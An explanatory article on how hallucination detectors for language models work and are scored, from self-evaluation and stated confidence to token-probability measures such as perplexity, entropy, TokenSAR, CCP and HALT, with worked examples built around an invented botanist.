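# How well hallucination detectors work on short and long answers, and with and without access to the model

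## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text piece by piece, at each step predicting what is likely to come next. These models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that a model states as fact but that is false or, when the model was given a source text, unsupported by that text. A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's output, or a part of it, is to be a hallucination. Some detectors ask the model to judge its own answer. Others use the probabilities that the model gave to its words, compare several answers to the same question, or apply a small classifier to the numbers inside the model. Uses of detectors differ greatly in how long the answers are and in how much of the model the person running the detector can see.

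### False, or only unsupported

The definition covers two faults, being unfaithful to a source and being factually wrong, and an answer can have one without the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models grew more capable, the word came to include factual errors as well. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model receives a text that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and it answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. A model can also faithfully repeat a source that is wrong.

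Lack of support is in principle the easier fault to check, because the evidence is provided with the answer. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test detectors, point out that evidence can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. Researchers must decide how to label the undetermined statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, count them as hallucinations, which is defensible but means that some of their "false" items may be true.

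A model that answers "I don't know" does not hallucinate under the definition above, because it states nothing as fact. Many studies define hallucination more loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-ran existing detection methods, the methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confidently wrong ones, even though readers can already tell that an openly uncertain answer may be wrong.

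### Looking it up

The obvious way to find a false statement is to check it against outside evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and checks every one against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses the same approach with the open web. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into facts, writes search queries for each, and judges from the results whether the fact is true.

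In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted about 36 searches per answer for FActScore and about 107 for SAFE, excluding calls to language models. Several newer systems used 3 to 19. Searching also doesn't settle every case. On a test set with human labels, SAFE accepted 66% of the unsupported claims as supported, and the system proposed in *EAVer* accepted 36%.

The detectors in the opening paragraph use only the model, with no outside evidence. This saves the searches, but it means they measure some sign in the model's behaviour or internal calculations that tends to accompany error, rather than truth itself. For example, some check whether repeated answers agree, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Belikova and Rykov call such agreement only an indirect proxy for factual support.

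### What the model computes, and who can see it

Ilse Marrow, a botanist invented for this example, was born in Leeds in 1871. Asked for her birth year, a model replies, "Ilse Marrow was born in 1874." This is a short answer with one checkable claim, which is false. Asked for a biography, the same model writes, "Ilse Marrow was a botanist. She was born in Leeds in 1874 and studied in Edinburgh. She wrote a handbook of mosses and won the Linnean Medal." This is a small example of a long answer. It makes six claims (botanist, Leeds, 1874, Edinburgh, the handbook, the medal), and two of them are false. The year is wrong, and Marrow never won the medal.

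A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The year 1874 might come out as two tokens, "18" and "74". Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "born in 18" it might put 0.40 on "74" and 0.35 on "71", and spread the rest over other years. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

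P(answer | question) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in order, and every factor also depends on the question.

The software that runs the model then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. Researchers call this sampling, and because of it the same question can produce 1874 on one try and 1871 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low values favour the most likely token, and a value of 1.0 leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that puts 16 detectors through the same tests, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question at temperature 1.0 for the detectors that need them.

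The model computes the probabilities last, after passing each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a hidden state for the token, a list of often thousands of numbers that holds the results of the calculation so far. It also computes attention patterns, which are weights that set how much the calculation for one token draws on each earlier token. None of this appears in the text the user reads.

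How much of it a detector can use depends on access. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels, each of which includes what the one before it offers:

| Access | What the user sees of "Ilse Marrow was born in 1874" | What a detector can work with |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only (black-box) | The sentence, and further answers on asking again | The model's stated confidence; disagreement between answers |
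| Probability (gray-box) | Also the 0.40 on "74" | How likely the model's own words were |
| Internal (white-box) | Also the hidden states, attention patterns and weights | Classifiers trained on the model's internal calculations |

Anyone with the hardware can have internal access to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download. A closed model is available only through its provider's interface, and the provider decides what outsiders see beyond the text. Papers label these kinds of access differently. Belikova and Rykov, for example, use a two-way split and count token probabilities as white-box, so a detector they call "white-box" may not need hidden states.

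### What the score attaches to

The one-line answer about Marrow's birth makes one claim, so a single score covers both the answer and the claim, and one true-or-false label fully describes its accuracy.

Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, a text counts as hallucinated if any of its claims is false, so Marrow's biography would get the same label with two false claims as with six. The label is even less useful for longer texts. If a model gets 95% of its claims right and its errors are independent, a text of 35 claims has only about a 17% chance of being free of error (0.95 to the power of 35). A detector that labelled whole texts could then call nearly all of them hallucinated and usually be correct, without helping anyone find the mistakes. Min and colleagues counted about 35 claims in the average ChatGPT biography of 2023, which was only about 155 words long. They also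 found that accuracy fell towards the end of a text, so tests on short answers alone can miss errors that appear only as a model keeps writing.

Going down to sentences does not help much. In the Marrow biography, two of the three sentences mix a false claim with true ones, and Min and colleagues found such mixtures in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Their remedy was to score the claims one by one and report the share that the evidence supports:

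f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of claims in y)

For the biography, f is 4/6, or 67%. That is a reasonable grade for the text, but a reader who wants to know what to distrust needs a verdict on each claim. This requires first splitting the text into claims, usually with another language model, and different ways of splitting it produce different claims and totals.

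Obeso and colleagues avoid cutting up the answer by scoring entities (names, dates, places and citations). An entity is a specific stretch of text, here "1874" or "Linnean Medal", so a detector can flag it as the model writes it. But some errors contain no false entity. If Marrow had taught in Edinburgh but never studied there, the claim that Marrow studied there would be false even though every name in the sentence was real. The smallest unit is the single token. The choice of token can matter, since in "1874" the "18" is correct and only the "74" is wrong.

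A detector can score a larger unit using the scores of its parts. Obeso and colleagues, for example, give each entity the highest score of any token inside it. But as Belikova and Rykov note, a score for the larger unit cannot be used to locate errors within it. If the whole biography gets a single score of 0.8, a reader cannot tell from that score that the errors are in the year and the medal.

### AUROC and false alarms

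Most detectors produce a risk score rather than a verdict, and the usual measure of how good those scores are is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of false items the detector catches against the share of true items it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one, an interpretation that *Resolving power* (2023) credits to work from 1966 and 1982. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

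It is easy to compute by hand. Take two false claims and two true ones from the biography, with made-up risk scores, and compare each false claim with each true one:

| | "botanist" (true), score 0.2 | "Leeds" (true), score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "1874" (false), score 0.9 | false claim scores higher | false claim scores higher |
| "Linnean Medal" (false), score 0.4 | false claim scores higher | false claim scores lower |

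The false claim has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. A tie would count as half, and AUROC is undefined when all the items are true or all are false, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) sets out. AUROC therefore describes how a detector performs on a collection of items, not on one short answer. It depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector had given "1874" a score of 0.61 instead of 0.9, AUROC would be the same, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 represents a 90% chance of error.

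To act on the scores, a user has to pick a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector in the table flags "1874" and "Leeds". It catches one of two false claims, a recall of 50%, and flags one of two true claims, a false-positive rate (or false-alarm rate) of 50%. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate at a level users might tolerate, commonly 10%, and report the recall at that rate.

This can separate detectors that AUROC puts level. Obeso and colleagues tested several on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model made by Meta. Two of them had an AUROC of 0.71, but at a 10% false-positive rate one caught 30% of the hallucinated entities and the other 39%. The best detector in that test reached an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 72%, so even a score that looks close to perfect left more than a quarter of the errors unflagged. (These comparisons hold within one test; scores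 from different benchmarks are hard to compare.)

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 10% wrongly flags one true answer in ten, which is perhaps modest for one-line answers. Suppose the same detector has a recall of 70% and checks a text with 50 true claims and 10 false ones. That recall is close to the best result above, if the result carries over from entities to claims. On average, the detector flags 7 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones. A reader who checks all 12 flagged claims finds errors in 7, a tolerable share, and misses the other 3 errors.

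On a more accurate text, with 50 true claims and 2 false ones, the same detector still raises 5 false alarms but catches 1.4 errors on average, so only about one flag in five is right. Its AUROC is unchanged. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis software, warns that when one class is rare, AUROC does not show how many of the flags are correct. If false alarms were independent, a text with 50 claims, all true, would get no flags only about once in 200 times. To average one false alarm per text, the user would have to set the cut-off for a false-positive rate of 2%, and the detector would then catch fewer of the real errors.

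## Asking the model to judge its own answer

The simplest way to detect hallucinations is to ask the model about its own answer, which researchers call self-evaluation. The user can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask whether the answer is true and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Both methods give a number between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from 1 to get a risk score.

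### Stated confidence and P(True)

With stated confidence, the model gives its answer along with a number or phrase for how confident it is. If asked for Ilse Marrow's birth year, it might reply "1874, 80%", which gives a risk score of 0.2. This method needs text-only access, so it works with any chatbot. *PIE* (2025) reprints two prompts from earlier work by Tian and colleagues. One asks for the answer and the confidence in a single reply, and the other asks for the answer first and the probability afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose from ten phrases, ranging from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

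A detector needs the model's confidence in a particular answer, so the model has to state that confidence after answering. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a confidence stated before the model has reasoned or answered can reflect only how hard the question is for the model.

For P(True), the user gives the model the question together with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the first option:

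P(True) = p("A" | question, proposed answer, true-or-false prompt)

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.3 after reading "1874", the risk score is 0.7. P(True) requires access to the model's probabilities, because the text output shows only "A" or "B". Without that access, researchers ask the model to write the probability as a number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) do this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* and still call the result P(True), so readers cannot tell from the name alone which kind of access a study had.

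Because these scores are supposed to be probabilities, researchers also check their calibration, meaning whether about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

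Brier = (1/N) × Σ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detecting its own wrong answers. For example, a model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by the AI company Anthropic. They tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the work used models trained only to continue text, without the further training that makes a chat assistant.

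The models did well at judging answers they had not written. Kadavath and colleagues took correct and randomly chosen incorrect options from existing multiple-choice tests and asked the models whether each was true. The largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were true, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for a typical answer was close to 50%. It still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and worked examples mostly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Small models' answers were also easier for models of every size to judge than large models' answers. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. For Marrow, a random wrong year such as 1790 should be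 easier for the model to reject than 1874, the year it produced.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers from the model, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asked it to judge one of them. In the Marrow example, the model would see 1874, 1871, 1874, 1869 and 1871 before judging 1874. Seeing its other attempts improved the model's self-evaluation significantly on trivia, arithmetic and a task of supplying a missing word. The gain was smaller for computer programs and written solutions to maths problems. Although these answers are longer, each received a single verdict, so the result provides little evidence about texts that make many separate factual claims.

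In another experiment, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether their own answer would be correct. After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on the missing-word task. They also tested a chat assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration.

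### How well stated confidence works in newer models

Stated confidence is often too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16% to 29% of the questions right on a hard ten-option exam, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Some replies contained no number that a program could read.

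An overconfident model can still detect errors, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the claims, and a user can move the cut-off. Overconfidence becomes a problem when the scores are too close together. If a model gives 95% to both "Leeds" and "1874", no cut-off can separate the true claim from the false one.

Reasoning before answering spreads the scores out. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps first, with ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B gave more than 80% of its answers one of two high confidence levels. A reasoning version had an ECE of 0.04 instead of 0.13, but its AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. The GLM-4 model gained more, from 0.68 to 0.78. (Two of the six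 reasoning models have identical figures throughout the main result tables, probably because of a copying error, so the count of 33 may be slightly off.)

Yoon and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning at different points and recorded its confidence at each one. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on but got worse when they removed the passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked.

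Meyer and colleagues report much higher AUROCs on 99 TriviaQA questions, 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. When they asked for the probability in a separate step, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.96. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, too few to rank the two ways of asking.

Results are worse on less familiar tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a question-answering test with models from six companies, the models gave a confidence above 80 for 120 of 167 wrong answers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%, while the Claude models were underconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test about the age of authors, the stated confidence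 of five of six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

Forecasts made before answering can be just as far off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast across 100 of them was 62%, but it settled only about 10%. Some of that gap probably comes from the selection, because picking problems with high forecasts tends to favor those where the forecast is too high.

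*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that more accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. A high AUROC on trivia is therefore weak evidence of how well stated confidence will work on other tasks.

Even on trivia, the confidence score depends on how the model is asked for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence, the scores of between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. They also found that automatic grading had marked several correct answers as wrong, for instance when the model wrote "Hazell" and the answer key had "James Hazell". Fixing these errors raised measured accuracy by three or four points and made both models look better calibrated, since confident correct answers were no longer counted as mistakes.

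### Turning sampled answers into options

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) extends the brainstorming idea. The model first gives its most likely answer, then samples several more at random. An entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another, groups the answers that agree in meaning. Each group becomes one option in a multiple-choice question, followed by "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability that the model, when given this question, assigns to the letter of its original answer.

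For Marrow, the options might be (A) 1874, (B) 1871, (C) 1869 and (D) None of the above. If the model assigns "A" a probability of 0.45, its confidence in 1874 is 0.45. Without the grouping, "1874" and "in 1874" could appear as separate options and split the probability between them.

Cao and colleagues measured what each step contributes, using eight extra samples per question. These are the AUROCs for two of their seven models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions:

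| | Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B, Natural Questions | Gemma-3-12B, TriviaQA | Gemma-3-12B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no other answers shown | 0.890 | 0.785 | 0.737 | 0.609 |
| Sampled answers as options, ungrouped | 0.874 | 0.741 | 0.914 | 0.787 |
| Sampled answers as options, grouped | 0.940 | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.843 |

Gemma gained most from simply seeing the alternatives. Ungrouped alternatives made Qwen's results worse, and only grouped ones improved on plain P(True). The method's confidence scores had lower (better) Brier scores than P(True) for all seven models, and the method was already competitive using two extra samples.

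The method needs access to the model's probabilities, though, as well as the separate entailment model. It probably also works less well when every sample contains the same mistake, because the only alternative is then "None of the above", and Kadavath and colleagues found their models strongly biased against that option.

### Long answers

A single confidence figure for Marrow's six-claim biography has no clear meaning. If each claim is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that the whole text is right is 53% (0.9 to the power of 6), while the expected share of true claims is 90%. A model could reasonably state either number, and a reader couldn't tell from either one that the year and the medal need checking.

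One solution is to train the model to rate its confidence in each sentence as it writes, as *LoVeC* (2025) does. The training penalizes high confidence in a false sentence, but not the false sentence itself. This method avoids having to split the text into claims, but only someone who can train the model can use it.

Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash to write exactly five checkable claims about each of 20 people and to give its confidence in each claim. Its confidence averaged 0.92 for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those that Wikipedia contradicted, with an AUROC of 0.88. But Wikipedia contradicted only five of the 100 claims, so each of those five accounts for a fifth of the AUROC. The prompt also produces a list rather than the prose that most users want.

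The other solution is to question the model after it has written an ordinary text. Asking claim by claim takes one request to split the text and another for each claim, or 36 requests for a biography with 35 claims. The split can also remove context, since "She studied in Edinburgh" is impossible to judge without knowing who "she" is. Asking sentence by sentence takes three requests for Marrow's biography instead of seven. But if the model flags "She was born in Leeds in 1874 and studied in Edinburgh", the reader doesn't know which part is wrong.

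Obeso and colleagues tested the sentence-level version in an appendix to their study of long answers. They had two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, write an answer, then quoted one sentence back and asked whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. Staying in the same conversation kept the sentence's pronouns and references clear. They tried many prompts, and asking about whole sentences worked better than asking about individual names or dates.

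Asking the model a yes-or-no question about its own answer reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The 70B model did substantially better than the 8B one. Obeso and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of the same question, which improved the results only marginally, so a badly worded prompt is unlikely to fully explain the weak results on long answers.

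Neither range carries over directly to real use. The TriviaQA set included only questions that a model had answered correctly five times out of five or wrongly five times out of five, which leaves out the borderline cases. For the long answers, the researchers dropped every sentence that mixed true and false entities, although Min and colleagues found that such mixtures are common in real text. The Llama models are also older than the frontier models above and do not reason before answering. It is unclear how much a newer reasoning model would narrow the gap, and the five false claims in Meyer and colleagues' biographies are too few to settle the question.

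### Errors about facts the model lacks

One objection to self-evaluation is that a model that doesn't know a fact can't notice an error about it. If the model never learned when Marrow was born, asking it whether 1874 is correct seems pointless.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to produce each fact and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. In all four model families, models needed less exposure to a fact to recognize the right answer than to produce it. This may be because judging requires only a choice between two tokens, while answering requires getting a whole sequence right.

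The researchers found the same pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores they proposed and rejected 88% of the false ones. For winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, models were not reliable at both tasks for any year. So the objection fails for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognize but not to recall, though it holds for facts that barely appear in the training data, which could well include an obscure botanist's birth year.

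Models are better at judging their own answers in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly at a higher rate than they produced correct steps. But a model can check a calculation by redoing it, which it can't do for a fact such as a birth year. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not meaningfully improve how well models judged facts. It led OpenAI's models to accept more statements, both true and false. Outdated facts are also a problem, because models trained on a new version of an invented fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as true.

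The basketball result probably overstates what self-evaluation can do, because the researchers, rather than the model, made up the false scores. A detector has to catch the model's own mistakes, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's own answers were harder for it to judge than answers from elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues studied some of the most stubborn of these mistakes, wrong answers that no rephrasing of the question corrects. When allowed to say "I don't know", the model admitted uncertainty on most of them, and their share of all wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%. But seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of those that remained, compared with 36% of the errors that some rephrasing did correct. Detectors that rely on the model's stated confidence did worst on the stubborn errors. That last comparison covers two detectors and two fairly small models, so it supports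 the objection but doesn't show how often the problem occurs in larger models.

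## Scoring an answer by its token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token as it writes an answer. Anyone with access to these probabilities can combine them into a risk score without the additional request that self-evaluation requires. The method assumes that a model that hasn't learned a fact will divide its probability among several candidates, as in the Marrow example, where the model gave 0.40 to "74" and 0.35 to "71".

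### From token probabilities to a score

The simplest score is the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities in the answer. It is the chance that the model would write exactly this text when sampling at temperature 1.0. Because the product soon becomes extremely small, software adds up logarithms instead:

−log P = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the risk score. With natural logarithms, the token "74", which has a probability of 0.40, adds 0.92.

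The average negative log-probability divides this sum by the number of tokens, to make answers of different lengths comparable. Perplexity turns the average back into a more readable number:

A = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

perplexity = exp(A)

If every token has a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity and A always rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. They need different cut-offs, though, and a score labelled "perplexity" may actually be A. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software library used in the paper returns A under that name.

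Next-token entropy also takes account of the tokens the model didn't choose. At position i it is

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model spreads the 0.25 left over after "74" and "71" evenly across 25 other years. The entropy is then 1.89. If it had instead put the whole remaining 0.60 on "71", the entropy would be only 0.67, even though the probability of "74" would be the same. Entropy therefore captures how many alternatives compete, and averaging it over the answer gives the mean token entropy.

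### Two effects of length

Sequence probability shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59, while a 200-token answer has a sequence probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A cut-off that suits the short answer would flag the long one, even though their token probabilities are the same.

Perplexity is 1.11 for both answers, so averaging solves this problem. It creates another, because one bad token disappears among many good ones:

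| Perplexity | 5 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| One token at 0.05, the others at 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.07 |

A 200-token text in which every token has a probability of 0.93 has a perplexity of 1.08, so perplexity ranks it as riskier than the text with the bad token. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026), perplexity reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on commonsense questions that a small Llama model answered with written reasoning. Dilution may be one reason for the low score.

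Averaging over tokens doesn't always remove the link between score and length either. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) examined translations by Llama-3.1-8B. In these translations, the length of the source sentence largely determines the length of the output, and quality hardly depends on length. The risk score from sequence probability rose with length, as expected, but averaging reversed the bias, so perplexity and mean token entropy fell as length increased.

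Dividing an answer's score by its length can make detection worse on short answers. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, tested four chat models on two sets of short questions, averaging each score over five sampled answers. Dividing by length lowered the mean AUROC from 0.675 to 0.644, and AUROC fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. However, they judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, and such labels can also be biased by length.

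### Improbable truths and probable falsehoods

A low sequence probability means only that the model was unlikely to write that exact text, and a true sentence can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model is certain that Marrow was a botanist but is equally likely to write "Marrow was a botanist", "She worked as a botanist" or any of eight other versions. Each of these true sentences has a probability of 0.1, lower than the 0.40 the model assigned to the false year.

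A model can also give a falsehood a high probability, for example when its training data repeat a misconception. The stubborn wrong answers that Kim and colleagues studied are real examples of such errors. Tokens within a false claim can also have high probabilities, because each probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the model has written that Marrow "won the Linnean", it may give "Medal" a probability of 0.99, although she never won it. Any sign of doubt would have come earlier, at "won" or "Linnean".

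One attempted remedy is to compute the answer's probability with and without the question, and measure how much the question raises it. If the answer is just as likely without the question, the question probably had little influence on it. This method was often among the weakest of the 46 detectors that Agnimo and colleagues compared.

They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on four tasks. Scores from token probabilities were among the best at finding wrong short answers to questions about Wikipedia pages. Detectors on the whole performed much closer to chance on RAGTruth, a collection of answers averaging 194 tokens. Human annotators had marked the statements in these answers that a supplied text did not support. The two tasks differ in the type of error as well as in length, so length may explain only part of the drop. Sequence probability had one of the highest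 average AUROCs over the four tasks, but its rank varied widely.

### Using the weakest token

If an average hides the bad token, a detector can use the worst token instead. One of the baselines in *CoT-UQ* (2025) takes the lowest token probability as the confidence in the whole answer:

confidence = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If one token has a probability of 0.05 and the others 0.95, scoring an answer by its lowest token probability gives 0.05 whether it has 5 tokens or 200. But a longer answer is more likely to contain an improbable token that is harmless, such as an unusual verb. If one token in 100 in true answers has a probability that low, independently of the others, about 5% of true 5-token answers contain one, compared with 87% of true 200-token answers. A cut-off of 0.05 would then flag most long answers, even true ones.

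Taking the minimum within each entity largely avoids this, because a name or date has only a few tokens however long the text is. "1874" would score 0.40, the probability of its token "74", and an odd verb elsewhere would not affect that score. This requires an extra step to find the entities. Obeso and colleagues still found that perplexity and entropy detected false entities in long text less well than they detected errors in short answers.

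### Weighting tokens by meaning

Duan and colleagues keep all the tokens but give more weight to those that matter to the meaning. In one example, a model answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. "Density" answers the question, but the model was most uncertain about "of". In answers from OPT-13B, an older open-weight model, they found that tokens that contributed little to the meaning accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

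To measure a token's relevance, a separate model compares the answer with and without that token and gives the two versions a similarity between 0 and 1:

rᵢ = 1 − similarity(answer, answer without token i)

Their token-level score, TokenSAR (SAR stands for Shifting Attention to Relevance), scales these values so that they add up to 1 and uses them as weights:

TokenSAR = Σ (rᵢ / Σ rⱼ) × (−log pᵢ)

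Here is the calculation for the answer "It was 1874", with made-up probabilities and weights:

| Token | Probability | −log p | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "was" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "18" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| "74" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Without weights, "It" accounts for 53% of the risk score, although the model could have started the sentence another way. With weights, "74" accounts for 94%.

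The weighting helped only slightly. In the same tests on four chat models, TokenSAR had a mean AUROC of 0.678, against 0.675 for the unweighted sum. The full SAR method, which also compares the five sampled answers with one another, reached 0.724, but that comparison alone scored 0.727. TokenSAR keeps filler words from obscuring the wrong year, but it is still an average, so in a biography with 35 claims the meaningful words of the other 34 also receive weight and dilute the error.

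Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), another detector in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, deals with wording more directly. At each position it takes the ten most likely tokens and uses an entailment model to sort them into those that preserve the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The score for the position leaves out the last group:

CCPᵢ = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicting))

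If the model gives "wrote" a probability of 0.50 and splits the rest between "published" and "authored", CCP is 1 as long as the entailment model treats all three as equivalent. For "74", CCP is at most 0.53 because the model gives 0.35 to "71", which contradicts it. The detector multiplies the scores for all positions, so the result still tends to shrink with length.

CCP was one of the two detectors that best combined a high average AUROC with a steady rank across tasks. However, the version Agnimo and colleagues ran compares isolated tokens, so the entailment model checks whether "71" contradicts "74" without the context showing that each is part of a birth year.

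### Reading the probabilities as a sequence

The scores so far use a fixed rule to reduce an answer to one number. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, instead train a small neural network to recognize patterns in how the probabilities change from token to token. For each token, the network receives the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 leading alternatives. In the 12 models they checked, these tokens usually cover 95% to 99.7% of the probability. The network also receives five derived quantities, including entropy and the chosen token's rank, but not the words themselves. It processes the sequence forwards and backwards, then averages only the 15% of positions with the strongest internal response, so that a short burst of uncertainty can still affect the result for a long answer.

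HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested on ten types of task, from summaries to mathematics. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false answers and for true ones. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall. With probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, HALT scored 67 out of 100 and perplexity scored 34.

This gap makes perplexity look worse than it is. Giving every answer the same label would score about 33, so the cut-off for perplexity evidently put almost all the answers on one side. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, shows a smaller difference on RAGTruth, 0.71 for HALT and 0.63 for perplexity. On FAVA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge, the figures were 0.61 and 0.46. HALT seems to pick up more than length, because its AUROC across the whole test set was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for length alone.

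Models other than Llama wrote most of these answers. Shapiro and colleagues fed each answer to Llama and recorded the probability it gave each token, which measures how unusual the text is for Llama, not how unsure the original model was. When Llama wrote the answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, a set of questions about a supplied passage, but 0.65 on CoQA, which asks such questions in a conversation, and 0.59 on one-sentence news summaries.

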